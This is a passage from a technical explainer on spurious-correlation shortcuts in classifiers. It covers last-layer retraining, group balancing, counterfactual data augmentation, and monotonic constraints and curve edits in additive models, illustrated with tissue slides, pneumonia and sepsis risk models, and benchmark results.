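3. Discard the last layer and fit a logistic regression to the network's representations of these balanced examples. A penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
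4. Repeat with ten different random subsamples and average the weights.

| Data | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Language inference (MNLI) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These results were about as good as Group DRO's. The method needs group labels only for the held-out examples, and refitting the layer takes minutes.

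The method works only if the representation contains the core feature in a form that a linear layer can use. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images that joined a digit to a vehicle, like those Shah and colleagues used. They could recover the vehicle from the representation almost as accurately as a network trained on vehicles alone when the digit matched the label in 99% of the images, but not when it matched in all of them.

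Retraining only the last layer also has less effect than retraining the whole network. Standard image networks tend to recognise objects by texture, and when shape and texture conflicted, one such network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images without the original textures raised this to 34.0%, while a network trained on such images from the start reached 81.4%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks can discard important features before the last layer. They refitted the classifier on features selected from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

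Earlier researchers had found that last-layer retraining could help even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation by varying the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately in the training and held-out data, while keeping the total amounts of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. The earlier gains seem to have come from held-out sets that were in fact better balanced, or from comparison with poorly trained networks.

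Their explanation also applies to automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which needs no group labels for the retraining step. AFR weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network assigns to the correct label and γ is a tuned constant. The formula also includes a factor that balances the labels. With γ = 4, a slide with p = 0.05 counts 37 times as much as one with p = 0.95. The network has not memorised the held-out slides, so its low probabilities fall mostly on minority examples and the weights roughly balance the groups. However, a mislabelled example would also get a high weight.

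All of these benchmarks have far more minority examples than the tissue data. In 2026, Delzer and Bender applied both methods to already trained networks, using correct group labels. The table gives the mean of the four group accuracies, followed by worst-group accuracy.

| Data | Smallest group | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, two minority groups | 8 | 55.3% / 9.2% | 63.2% / 23.0% | 72.6% / 53.9% |
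| Tissue, one minority group | 8 | 75.4% / 42.1% | 81.8% / 60.5% | 81.0% / 75.6% |
| Hair colour, two minority groups | 8 | 72.7% / 38.2% | 73.1% / 35.8% | 73.0% / 39.4% |
| Ovarian follicles | 93 | 72.5% / 48.1% | 82.7% / 70.8% | 79.2% / 66.7% |

Because the smallest group had eight images, last-layer retraining had only 32 images to learn from. The last layer of this type of network takes 512 inputs, so it can fit 32 images perfectly in many ways, most of which will not work on new slides. The 32 images also came from the training data, which the network had already memorised. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that this probably weakened the method. They also left out the penalty that Kirichenko and colleagues used, so their results may understate what last-layer retraining can do with so little data. The method did better on the follicle data, where it had 372 images to learn from, though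 the test set had only about 150.

Getting group labels is another obstacle. When Delzer and Bender took the labels from clusters of heatmaps, both methods lost about four points of mean group accuracy on the tissue slides with one minority group. For the slides with two minority groups, they could not get usable labels from the clusters.

### What balancing removes and what it leaves

Balancing removes any useful information that the shortcut feature carries. Suppose a slide looks ten times as typical of cancer as of healthy tissue. A model trained on balanced groups gives a probability of 10/11, or 91%. But if the slide comes from the screening hospital, where 8 of 400 slides show cancer, the true probability is (10 × 8) / (10 × 8 + 392), or 17%. The model would cause false alarms for patients at that hospital. If the mix of patients at each hospital is known and stable, the developer can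 restore this information by multiplying the model's odds by 8/392 for the screening hospital. This makes the assumption explicit and easy to change, whereas a network that learned it from the slide's colour would apply it to any pink slide.

Full balance isn't always best for the worst group either. In experiments by Hill and colleagues, worst-group accuracy on language inference fell as the groups approached equal size, and they cite evidence that the majority groups should stay over-represented for this task. One possible reason is that negation, which defines those groups, is partly a legitimate cue. In the extreme case, a model could learn nothing from a text dataset in which no word or combination of words was more common with one label than another.

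Balancing one feature also leaves other shortcuts in place, which Schrouff and colleagues suspected had happened with the celebrity faces. Balancing several features at once soon leaves some groups with too few examples, because each additional two-valued feature doubles the number of groups. Suppose the two hospitals' slides also differ in sharpness, and sharpness matches colour in 98% of the slides in every group. Of the 8 healthy purple slides, the expected number with the sharpness typical of pink ones is 8 × 0.02 = 0.16, so there are probably none. Weighting cannot balance an empty group, so someone has to collect or create the missing images.

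## Adding counterexamples

When too few slides contradict the shortcut, a developer can add more pink slides with cancer and purple slides without it. The developer can get these counterexamples by collecting new cases or by editing existing slides, either by hand or with a generative model.

### What a counterexample must get right

A pathologist can label a real counterexample in the usual way, but real counterexamples are hard to find. Only 2% of each hospital's slides contradict the shortcut, so finding 100 new pink slides with cancer would mean searching about 5,000 slides from the screening hospital. A third hospital might supply them faster. But if that hospital sends only cancer slides and its scanner leaves its own mark, the mark becomes a new shortcut.

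An edit can change the shortcut feature and keep the label, for example by recolouring a purple cancer slide pink. It can also keep the purple cast, replace the cancerous tissue with healthy tissue, and change the label. Either way, it should change only the feature it targets. If recolouring also blurs the slides, the model can learn that a blurred pink slide means cancer. The label must also match the edited slide. If an edit erases a small tumour and the slide is still labelled "cancer", training on that slide makes the model less likely to use the tissue.

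Recoloured slides also add no new tissue. If the screening hospital's tumours are smaller, recoloured copies of the other hospital's large tumours will do little to help the model find the small ones.

### How many are needed

Adding m images to each minority group lowers the correlation between colour and diagnosis to (384 − m) / (400 + m). The last column below applies if the developer looks for real cases at the same two hospitals.

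| Added to each minority group | Total images | Correlation | Accuracy of a colour-only model | New slides to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0.96 | 98% | 0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.57 | 78% | 10,000 |
| 200 | 1,200 | 0.31 | 65% | 20,000 |
| 384 | 1,568 | 0 | 50% | 38,400 |

Removing the correlation completely requires nearly doubling the data. Recolouring requires no search, because adding one recoloured copy of every slide puts exactly 400 images in each group.

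A partial correction may be enough. According to Marty and colleagues' compression account, adding 100 images to each minority group would raise the limit on a tissue model's extra description length from 113 to about 750 bits.

But a few counterexamples can create new shortcuts. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (Hackstein and Bender, 2025) considers an irrelevant feature that half of all images have. The chance that it takes the same value in all n examples of a rare class is 2^(1−n). The same reasoning applies to a rare group. With eight slides, the chance is 1 in 128, so out of 1,000 independent features of this kind, about eight would appear to mark the group. With 20 slides, the chance for each feature is about 1 in 500,000.

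### Edits by people

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowdworkers to edit text so that its label changed. For film reviews, the workers had to reverse the sentiment, keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. They spent about five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65 for it. The researchers read every revised review, rejected about 2%, and ended up with 1,707 pairs for training. They also collected edited sentence pairs for language inference and had other workers check the new labels. The whole study cost $10,778.

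The workers had no reason to change words like "romantic" or "horror", which had predicted sentiment in the original reviews. Each of these words now appeared in both the positive and negative versions of a review, so it no longer predicted sentiment. The table compares training on about 3,400 original reviews with training on the 1,707 pairs, which is the same amount of text.

| Model | Training data | Original reviews | Revised reviews | Amazon reviews |
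|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (SVM) | Originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% |
| Linear classifier (SVM) | Pairs | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% |
| BERT | Originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| BERT | Pairs | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

The Amazon results are better evidence because the revised test reviews reflect the same editors' habits as the revised training reviews. A linear classifier trained only on revised reviews scored 91.2% on other revised reviews but 58.3% on originals, and BERT distinguished revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy.

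These models lost less than two points of accuracy on ordinary data. The loss was larger for language inference, where BERT's accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs fell from 77.8% to 73.5%. The proportion of edited examples also affected accuracy. When Kaushik and colleagues mixed the same revised reviews into 19,000 originals, the linear classifier reached only 76.2% on revised reviews.

### Edits that change the model's answer

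The crowdworkers edited their reviews without knowing what any particular model had learned. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses the model's own behaviour to decide what to edit. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a training image and have an image generator alter it slightly until the classifier changes its answer. The result must still look realistic.
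2. Show both versions to a teacher, such as a pathologist, who decides whether the true label has changed.
3. If it has changed, the classifier responded to a core feature, so discard the new image. If it has not, the classifier responded to a shortcut, so add the image to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier and repeat. Keep the version whose edits, on validation images, most often changed the true label.

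Suppose a classifier that uses only colour labels a purple slide as cancer. The generator can change that label by turning the slide pink, even if nobody suspected colour in advance. The pathologist sees that the tumour is still there, so the method adds a pink cancer slide to the training data, which had none.

Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five tasks, the first four with 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96. In the fifth, the number of cell layers around an egg cell determines the stage of an ovarian follicle, but the follicle's size usually indicates the stage too. The figures are means of the four group accuracies.

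| Task | Shortcut feature | Uncorrected | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicle stage | Follicle size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD also worked on the squares and the smiling faces when the minority groups were empty. The competing methods had perfect group labels, which CFKD does not need. But CFKD had the advantage of a teacher network trained on data without the shortcut, and a developer with such data could simply use that second network. The results show what the method can do with a very good teacher, and a pathologist judging artificial tissue might do worse. The team tried a human teacher only on the squares, with a weaker correlation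 of 0.6, and it helped.

The choice of image generator matters just as much. On the tissue slides, the team's own generator raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, but with three alternatives accuracy stayed at 55.3% or fell. Accuracy rose less, from 70.6% to 75.2%, for a linear classifier built on a large pathology model.

Hackstein and Bender used a variant that keeps every edited image, with whatever label the teacher gives it. They applied it to data with a rare class and no deliberately added shortcut. With 100 examples of the rare class and ten times as many of the other, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 77.6% to 89.6% for smiling faces and from 87.8% to 92.0% for tissue. With 200 rare tissue examples and 30 times as many others, the F1 score didn't improve.

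### When the teacher is wrong

As a control, Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher with one that accepted or discarded images at random. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance, so generating more images doesn't help unless the teacher judges their labels well.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, calculates how many of a teacher's mistakes a simple linear model can tolerate. The harmful mistake is to accept an edit and keep the old label when the edit was meant to change only the shortcut but also changed the core feature. Suppose the core feature points to the right label with probability p, and one shortcut that the edits do not cover does so with probability r. If the share of bad edits is below (p − r) / (2p − 1), the model still gets every group right among examples whose core feature is intact. With p = 0.95 and r = 0.90, that limit is 5.6%. If the edits cover every shortcut,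 the limit is 50%.

In experiments on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, bad edits also did less harm when both shortcuts were edited. With edits to the background only, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits were bad. With edits to both, it fell from 98.2% to 85.9% when 10% were bad. Bad edits are a greater risk for a network that fits its training data perfectly. In one simulation with noiseless data, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

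Alavi recommends checking a random sample of accepted edits by hand. If a sample of 50 contains no errors, the error rate is below about 5.8% with 95% confidence. This is slightly above the 5.6% limit in the example above, so 50 edits would not be quite enough to show that the limit is met.

### Counterfactuals written by language models

Language models can now write counterexamples in place of crowdworkers. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) first searched a language-inference dataset for phrases that predicted the label. For instance, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" had the label "contradiction". A language model then edited the premise, but not the hypothesis, to change the label, so that the same phrase appeared with two different labels. A panel of language models checked each edit,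 and a single vote against an edit was enough to reject it.

Román Jaimes fine-tuned a small classifier on 14,631 such pairs and an equal amount of ordinary data, which changed on every pass, to keep the classifier from forgetting its original task. The share of test pairs in which it got both versions right rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary data fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. The test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs and targeted the same kind of phrase, so the gain may not extend to other shortcuts. The model that wrote the edits was also on the panel that judged them. Ravuru and Srivastava used separate models for writing and judging, which are less likely to miss the same errors.

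These are still minimal edits, which tend to resemble one another. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) generated looser rewrites of film reviews, which in some settings worked better as training data than human edits. *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) departs further from the original text. It uses a language model to break a text into subject-predicate-object statements, change those that determine the label, shuffle or drop some of the neutral ones, and write a new text from the result. Jin and colleagues report better accuracy than with other augmentation methods in most of their tests.

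To decide which words to change, CoBA trains several classifiers and treats a word as a core feature if most of them rely on it. It treats words that only a few rely on as shortcuts and leaves them in place. This rule is doubtful because classifiers trained on the same data can all learn the same shortcut. If most of them relied on "not", CoBA would treat it as a core feature. A developer can add shortcuts to the list by hand, but only those they already know about.

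### Edits that cover too few core features

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why edits that change the label can make a model worse. Suppose cancer changes both the cell nuclei and the structure of the tissue, but an editor makes slides look healthy by changing only the nuclei. Each pair then has the same tissue structure with opposite labels, so the model learns to ignore structure as well as colour. In the paper's linear model, this can cause more error than using no edits. Recolouring avoids the problem because it leaves every sign of cancer in place.

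They found the same effect in the sentence pairs that Kaushik and colleagues collected. A model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79.3% on new edits of that type, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. But on edits that added or removed a negation, it scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on ordinary examples.

The edits also strengthened the negation shortcut, because "not" predicted contradiction even better in the edited data than in the original. On sentence pairs that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

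Joshi and He found that, with the training set fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on a different dataset rose as they included more types of edit. Simply collecting more edits did not have the same effect. Edited data beat ordinary data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples, presumably because workers kept making the same few kinds of change. BERT did about equally well with either kind of data, while RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, did worse with edited data (70.0%) than with ordinary data (73.8%).

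### Fixing one shortcut and exposing another

Editing the shortcut feature has a different weakness, which is that repairing one shortcut can make the model rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a dataset called UrbanCars, in which a model must tell city cars from country cars. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) and an object beside the car (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the label 95% of the time. The table shows how accuracy changed after one or both shortcuts were repaired.

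| Repair | Usual mix of images | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Edits to both | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

Repairing one shortcut, the background or the object, made the model much less accurate when only the other was misleading. Either repair raised accuracy when both were misleading. This was the worst group, so anyone who looked only at it would have seen an improvement and missed the damage.

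Alavi's linear model explains this pattern. Each feature adds its strength to a total if it points to the right answer and subtracts it otherwise, and the model is right if the total is above zero. For example, the car might have a strength of 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5.

| Group | No repair | Background repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither misleads | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
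| Only background misleads | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Only object misleads | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Both mislead | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The background had been compensating for the misleading object. The repair removed that compensation, without necessarily making the model rely more on the object. Covering another shortcut never lowers the worst total in this model, but not every shortcut needs covering. If the car's strength were 3, it would outweigh the object on its own, and repairing the background would be enough.

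The effect can be large when there are many shortcuts. Alavi trained a network to tell cats from dogs in images with eight artificial shortcuts and covered four of them with edits. Accuracy fell by 42.4 percentage points on images in which only the other four were misleading. So making a model robust to some shortcuts does not automatically make it robust to the rest.

Li and colleagues also studied ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Many of its training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and stamping a similar watermark on every test image cut one network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Editing the training images to vary their texture or background seemed to strengthen this shortcut, since the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. But ImageNet has only 50 test images of cartons, so the difference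 is only three images, which is much weaker evidence than the results from UrbanCars.

### Editing several features at once

The last row of the UrbanCars results comes from *Last Layer Ensemble*, the remedy Li and colleagues propose. It makes one type of edit for each known shortcut and trains a separate final layer on each type. A small classifier estimates which type of edit a new image most resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. On ImageNet, this cut the accuracy lost to the watermark from 25.4 to 6.2 points and the accuracy lost to changed backgrounds from 5.2 to 3.8 points, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 76.3%. A single final layer trained on all the edits did slightly worse against the watermark and barely reduced the loss from changed backgrounds.

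This requires someone to know the shortcuts and have a suitable edit for each. Alavi's method, PEEL, can search for shortcuts automatically. It compares the images a model gets wrong with those it gets right most confidently, uses a language model to generate possible differences, and tests each one by editing images. It then retrains the model on the edits that changed the model's output and passed an audit. The table gives worst-group accuracy with exact edits, which replace one known component of a composite image, and with edits by a generative model.

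| Data | Uncorrected | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| Hair colour | 44.8% | Not available | 42.8% |

The search usually identified the right shortcuts, so most of the shortfall comes from the editing. The generator rarely damaged the bird or the car, but only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the automatic check had changed the background. Exact edits are possible for birds and cars because researchers assembled those images from separate parts. For hair colour, the shortcut is gender, which nobody can swap in a photograph the way they can swap a background. In one run, the audit rejected the direct edit to gender and left only an edit to beards and an irrelevant edit. In the other two runs, it left no edits to train on.

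## Constraining what the model may learn

A developer can also restrict the model itself, without changing the data or the inputs. Some restrictions are built into the model, so they hold on any data. For example, the developer can allow only models in which changing "no asthma" to "asthma" never lowers the predicted risk. A penalty, which increases the training loss when the model does something unwanted, is weaker because the model will still do it if the gain in fit outweighs the penalty.

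Constraints built into the model suit tabular data, where an expert can say whether each input should raise or lower the prediction. Images and text usually need penalties instead, because nobody can say, for example, whether a brighter pixel should raise the predicted probability of cancer.

### Additive models and monotonic constraints

A generalised additive model has the form g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ), sometimes with extra terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for pairs of inputs. Each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and g converts the expected outcome to a suitable scale, such as log-odds for a risk of death. If g gives log-odds and every curve is a straight line, the model is logistic regression.

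Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model has 46 single terms and 10 pairs, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. Neural networks in the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same dataset, so the readable model lost little or no accuracy.

A *monotonic constraint* requires that the prediction never falls (or never rises) as one input increases and all others stay the same. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, can enforce this during training. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) explains that the XGBoost and LightGBM libraries reject splits in the wrong direction and limit the values at the ends of the branches.

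Suppose risk must rise with age, and a tree splits patients at age 60, giving the younger ones a score of 0.1 and the older ones 0.3. The constraint allows this split. XGBoost's basic method then keeps scores in every later branch at or below the midpoint, 0.2, on the younger side and at or above it on the older side. Without these bounds, a later split on blood pressure could give some younger patients 0.4, and an older patient with the same blood pressure might score lower. The bounds make each tree monotonic in age, so the sum of the trees is monotonic too.

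Lattice networks enforce the rule differently. A lattice is a table of values at the corners of a grid, and the model interpolates between them. For example, the inputs might be age, scaled from 0 to 1, and asthma, which is 0 or 1. Without asthma, the corner values might be 0.1 at age 0 and 0.3 at age 1, and with asthma 0.2 and 0.5. Halfway along the age scale, the predictions are 0.2 without asthma and 0.35 with it. Both predictions average their corner values with the same weights, so if asthma raises the score at both ends of the age scale, it does so everywhere between them. Training only has to keep the corner values in order. A lattice with two values per input needs 2ᵈ corners for d inputs, so a network combines many small lattices, and its output is monotonic if every layer is.

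An additive model also allows the developer to enforce monotonicity after training, with *isotonic regression*. It finds the ordered values closest to the original curve, measured by squared change and weighted by the number of patients. Suppose a risk curve has four bins:

| Bin | Patients | Original score | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
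| 3 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Only bins 2 and 3 are out of order. Their weighted average is (30 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.3) / 40 = 0.45, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so the procedure stops there. The total squared change is 30 × 0.05² + 10 × 0.15² = 0.3. Raising bin 3 to 0.5 would make it 0.4, and lowering bin 2 to 0.3 would make it 1.2. But averaging lowers the scores of the 30 patients in bin 2, so a physician who is mainly afraid of missing sick patients may prefer to raise bin 3 instead.

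### Physicians edit two models

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool for editing the curves of an additive model on screen. The user can select part of a curve and flatten it, interpolate across it, make it monotonic or set it to zero. The tool shows how each edit changes accuracy for all patients and for those affected, and keeps a history so that the user can undo edits.

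In one session, a physician and three researchers discussed edits to a pneumonia model trained on the same records that Caruana and colleagues used, and one of the researchers made the edits. They set the asthma term to zero, so asthma no longer affects the score. Wang and colleagues call this edit conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk.

They also changed the age curve, where risk jumped at 86 and dropped after 100. Because of the jump, slightly younger patients might not have received the care they needed, so the group replaced it with a straight line from 81 to 87. After the drop, the model gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger. People who live that long may be unusually robust, or the drop may come from a handful of outliers. The physicians did not want to withhold care on weak evidence, so the group gave these patients the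 same risk as slightly younger ones. Accuracy fell by 0.0004. Among the 28 patients affected, the edited model misclassified two more survivors as deaths. The tool also showed that these patients were disproportionately women.

The other model used 26,564 patient records to predict which children in a hospital should receive treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk was correctly high for both low and high temperatures, but the curve had a peak at 96°F with no physiological explanation and several dips during fever. One dip, at 103–104°F, may have reflected delayed treatment while doctors waited to see whether drugs brought the fever down. The physician removed the peak, flattened that dip and made the curve monotonic from 104 to 105.5°F. The physician worried that a child might die because their temperature fell into one of the dips and the model raised no alarm.

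For breathing rates above the normal range, the physician chose isotonic regression over a straight line. A straight line would have removed the curve's plateau at moderately raised rates, which are common in asthma and bronchiolitis, conditions that rarely call for sepsis treatment.

The physician's blood pressure edits depended on which prediction errors were more acceptable. Only 19 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool had readings more than 20 points below normal for their age, and most of those readings were probably mismeasured. The physician still assigned these patients a high risk, because a false alarm is safer than a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues note that a physician might make the opposite choice in prostate cancer screening, where false positives do more harm.

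### Data scientists disagree

Wang and colleagues also gave the tool to seven data scientists, with a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. The predicted chance of repayment was low for people with almost no debt, rose until debt payments reached 3% of income, and fell above 8%. One suggested task was to raise the prediction for people with almost no debt.

Five of the seven participants thought the original pattern made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the score anyway. One wanted a monotonic relationship and expected other inputs, such as the number of open accounts, to capture inexperience. The other did not want to penalize people for having no debt. A third participant kept the pattern but smoothed out small bumps that they considered overfitting, and a fourth would have asked finance experts first.

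The participants also disagreed about editing itself. One thought it more objective to retrain the model until it learned the expected patterns. Another warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Two others found editing natural, since they already revised models with domain experts. All seven had seen counterintuitive patterns in their own work, and several had to remove them. One reason was that US lenders must explain refusals to applicants. The participants had volunteered through the website of a library for additive models, so their enthusiasm for the tool is weak evidence that others would like it.

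A developer who retrains until the curve looks right is also editing the model, but leaves no record of what they changed or why. GAM Changer keeps a history of edits, so others can at least challenge the decision.

### Why average accuracy hardly registers an edit

The fall of 0.0004 in accuracy amounts to two of the 5,000 patients in the tool, but it is 7 percentage points among the 28 patients affected. Accuracy also changes only when an edit moves a prediction across the threshold. If an edit raises a patient's risk of death from 5% to 20%, the model still predicts survival at the usual threshold of 50%, so accuracy stays the same. But if the hospital admits everyone with a risk above 10%, that patient is admitted because of the edit.

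A more sensitive measure can be worse, because the test records contain the same distortion as the training records. In the invented example with 1,000 asthmatics, 5% died with intensive care and 20% would have died with ordinary care. Correcting their predicted risk from 5% to 20% worsens their average log-loss on the records from 0.20 to 0.29, so a developer who accepts only edits that improve the score would reject the correct repair. The developer has to justify such an edit with medical knowledge or data on patients who received ordinary care.

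### What monotonic constraints cost

Koklev compared boosted trees with and without monotonic constraints on five public loan and bankruptcy datasets, using three software libraries. Both kinds of model had the same training data, test data and range of settings. Constraints lowered the AUC by between roughly zero and 2.9% of its value, so an AUC of 0.800 would fall to about 0.777 in the worst case. The loss was usually below 0.2% on large datasets. The largest losses, of 2–3%, came on smaller datasets where many inputs had constraints.

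These losses in performance are for carefully chosen constraints, because Koklev left inputs unconstrained if their direction was unclear. The test data also came from the same sources as the training data, though the largest dataset's test data came from later years. The benchmark therefore measures how much constraints reduce performance in familiar conditions, but provides little evidence of how much they help when a shortcut fails.

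There is some evidence that monotonic constraints improve models, though none of it is strong. In scikit-learn's *Monotonic Constraints*, constrained trees fitted to artificial data follow the general trend instead of the variations around it. Koklev mentions anecdotal evidence that constraints reduce overfitting in small samples, and one of the seven data scientists said that enforcing monotonicity had made models more accurate in use.

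### Wrong constraints and constraints that proxies get round

A constraint in the wrong direction can flatten a curve, though it does not reverse it. If the values in the four bins above had to fall instead of rise, isotonic regression would give every patient the overall average of 0.5. The ten patients in the lowest bin would go from 0.2 to 0.5, and the input would no longer affect the model's output. A single constraint over the whole range is also wrong for a U-shaped relationship, such as the one between temperature and sepsis, because it stops the model from learning the higher risk at one end. One of the data scientists liked GAM Changer because it could make each side of such a curve monotonic in its own direction.

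Even a correct constraint can fail if the model can learn the same effect from another feature. Garve, in *Monotone models*, asked the developers of the InterpretML library to add monotonic constraints to their additive models. Caruana, one of the developers, replied that constraining only some features is risky. If the data contain two copies of a feature and only one is constrained, training uses the other to undo the constraint. The model is then monotonic in the constrained column, but its predictions for real patients may not be, because both copies always change together.

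A partial proxy has a weaker version of the same effect. Suppose a linear model gives asthma a weight of −1 and wheezing a weight of 0.3, and the slope when predicting asthma from wheezing is 0.5. If the asthma weight may not be negative, training sets it to zero, which is the same as dropping the column. Wheezing then takes over part of asthma's effect, and its weight becomes 0.3 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.2. The model satisfies the constraint on asthma but now lowers the predicted risk of everyone who wheezes. Setting the asthma weight to zero after training instead leaves the weight on wheezing at 0.3.

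For this reason, the InterpretML developers almost always recommend editing after training. They make exceptions for exploratory work and for cases where the real process is certain to be monotonic, as in some physical systems. Caruana also agreed that constraining the model during training is best if every feature must be monotonic. Garve and other users objected that a later edit only changes what the model has learned, whereas training under a constraint lets the other terms adjust. That is true, but when the data are misleading, this adjustment brings the shortcut back.

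Editing one curve may not remove an effect when inputs are correlated. When Garve trained an additive model on data with a duplicated column, the model split the effect equally between the two copies. Zeroing one copy would have left half the effect in place. If the wheezing curve already includes part of the asthma pattern, an expert has to find and edit that curve too. Pairwise terms can also break monotonicity even if the single-feature curve is monotonic.

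### Penalising the use of irrelevant inputs

In a neural network there are no separate curves to edit, but a penalty can discourage it from responding to chosen inputs. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, minimise the following loss:

Σ −log(probability of the correct label) + λ₁ Σ (Aₙd × ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the last is a standard penalty on large values of the weights θ. In the middle term, the mask A is 1 wherever someone has marked input d as irrelevant in example n, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The derivative measures how much the log-probabilities would change if that input changed slightly. Training therefore pushes the network to give the right answers while staying insensitive to the marked inputs.

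The loss above uses log-probabilities because they worked best, and a two-class logistic model suggests why. If the weight on the marked input is w and the model is 90% confident, the derivative of the probability with respect to that input is only 0.09w, so penalizing it would have little effect on confident predictions. The derivative used in the loss has magnitude 0.8w.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. A network trained without the penalty scored 99.6% on the training data and 55% on the test data. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level of a network trained on digits without squares. In a simpler dataset of small coloured images, marking 50 examples, or 0.2% of the data, was enough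 to change which rule the network learned, as long as every training batch included some of them.

The penalty strength λ₁ is hard to choose because validation data usually contain the same shortcut, so a model trained without the penalty may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss. In their tests, setting λ₁ ten times too high or too low made little difference, but a much stronger penalty reduced the network to guessing.

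If nobody knows which inputs to mark, the method can search for alternatives. It trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest derivatives, trains another network that must avoid relying on them, and repeats. An expert then chooses among the resulting models. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already had normal accuracy, although later ones sometimes used the squares again.

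Marking inputs works for a square or a watermark, but not for a colour cast. A derivative also describes only small changes. Suppose colour is −1 for pink slides and 1 for purple ones. A network's output can be flat near both values and steep in between. Its derivatives at the training slides are close to zero, yet recolouring a slide still changes the answer.

### Penalising a direction inside the network

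For shortcuts spread across the image, *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) applies the penalty to the internal representation. Its method, RR-ClArC (Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation), finds a direction h that represents the shortcut feature at some layer. It then fine-tunes the later layers with the extra loss (∇ₐf(a) · h)², where a is the representation and f is the part of the network that turns it into an output. The loss is zero if a small step along h leaves the output unchanged.

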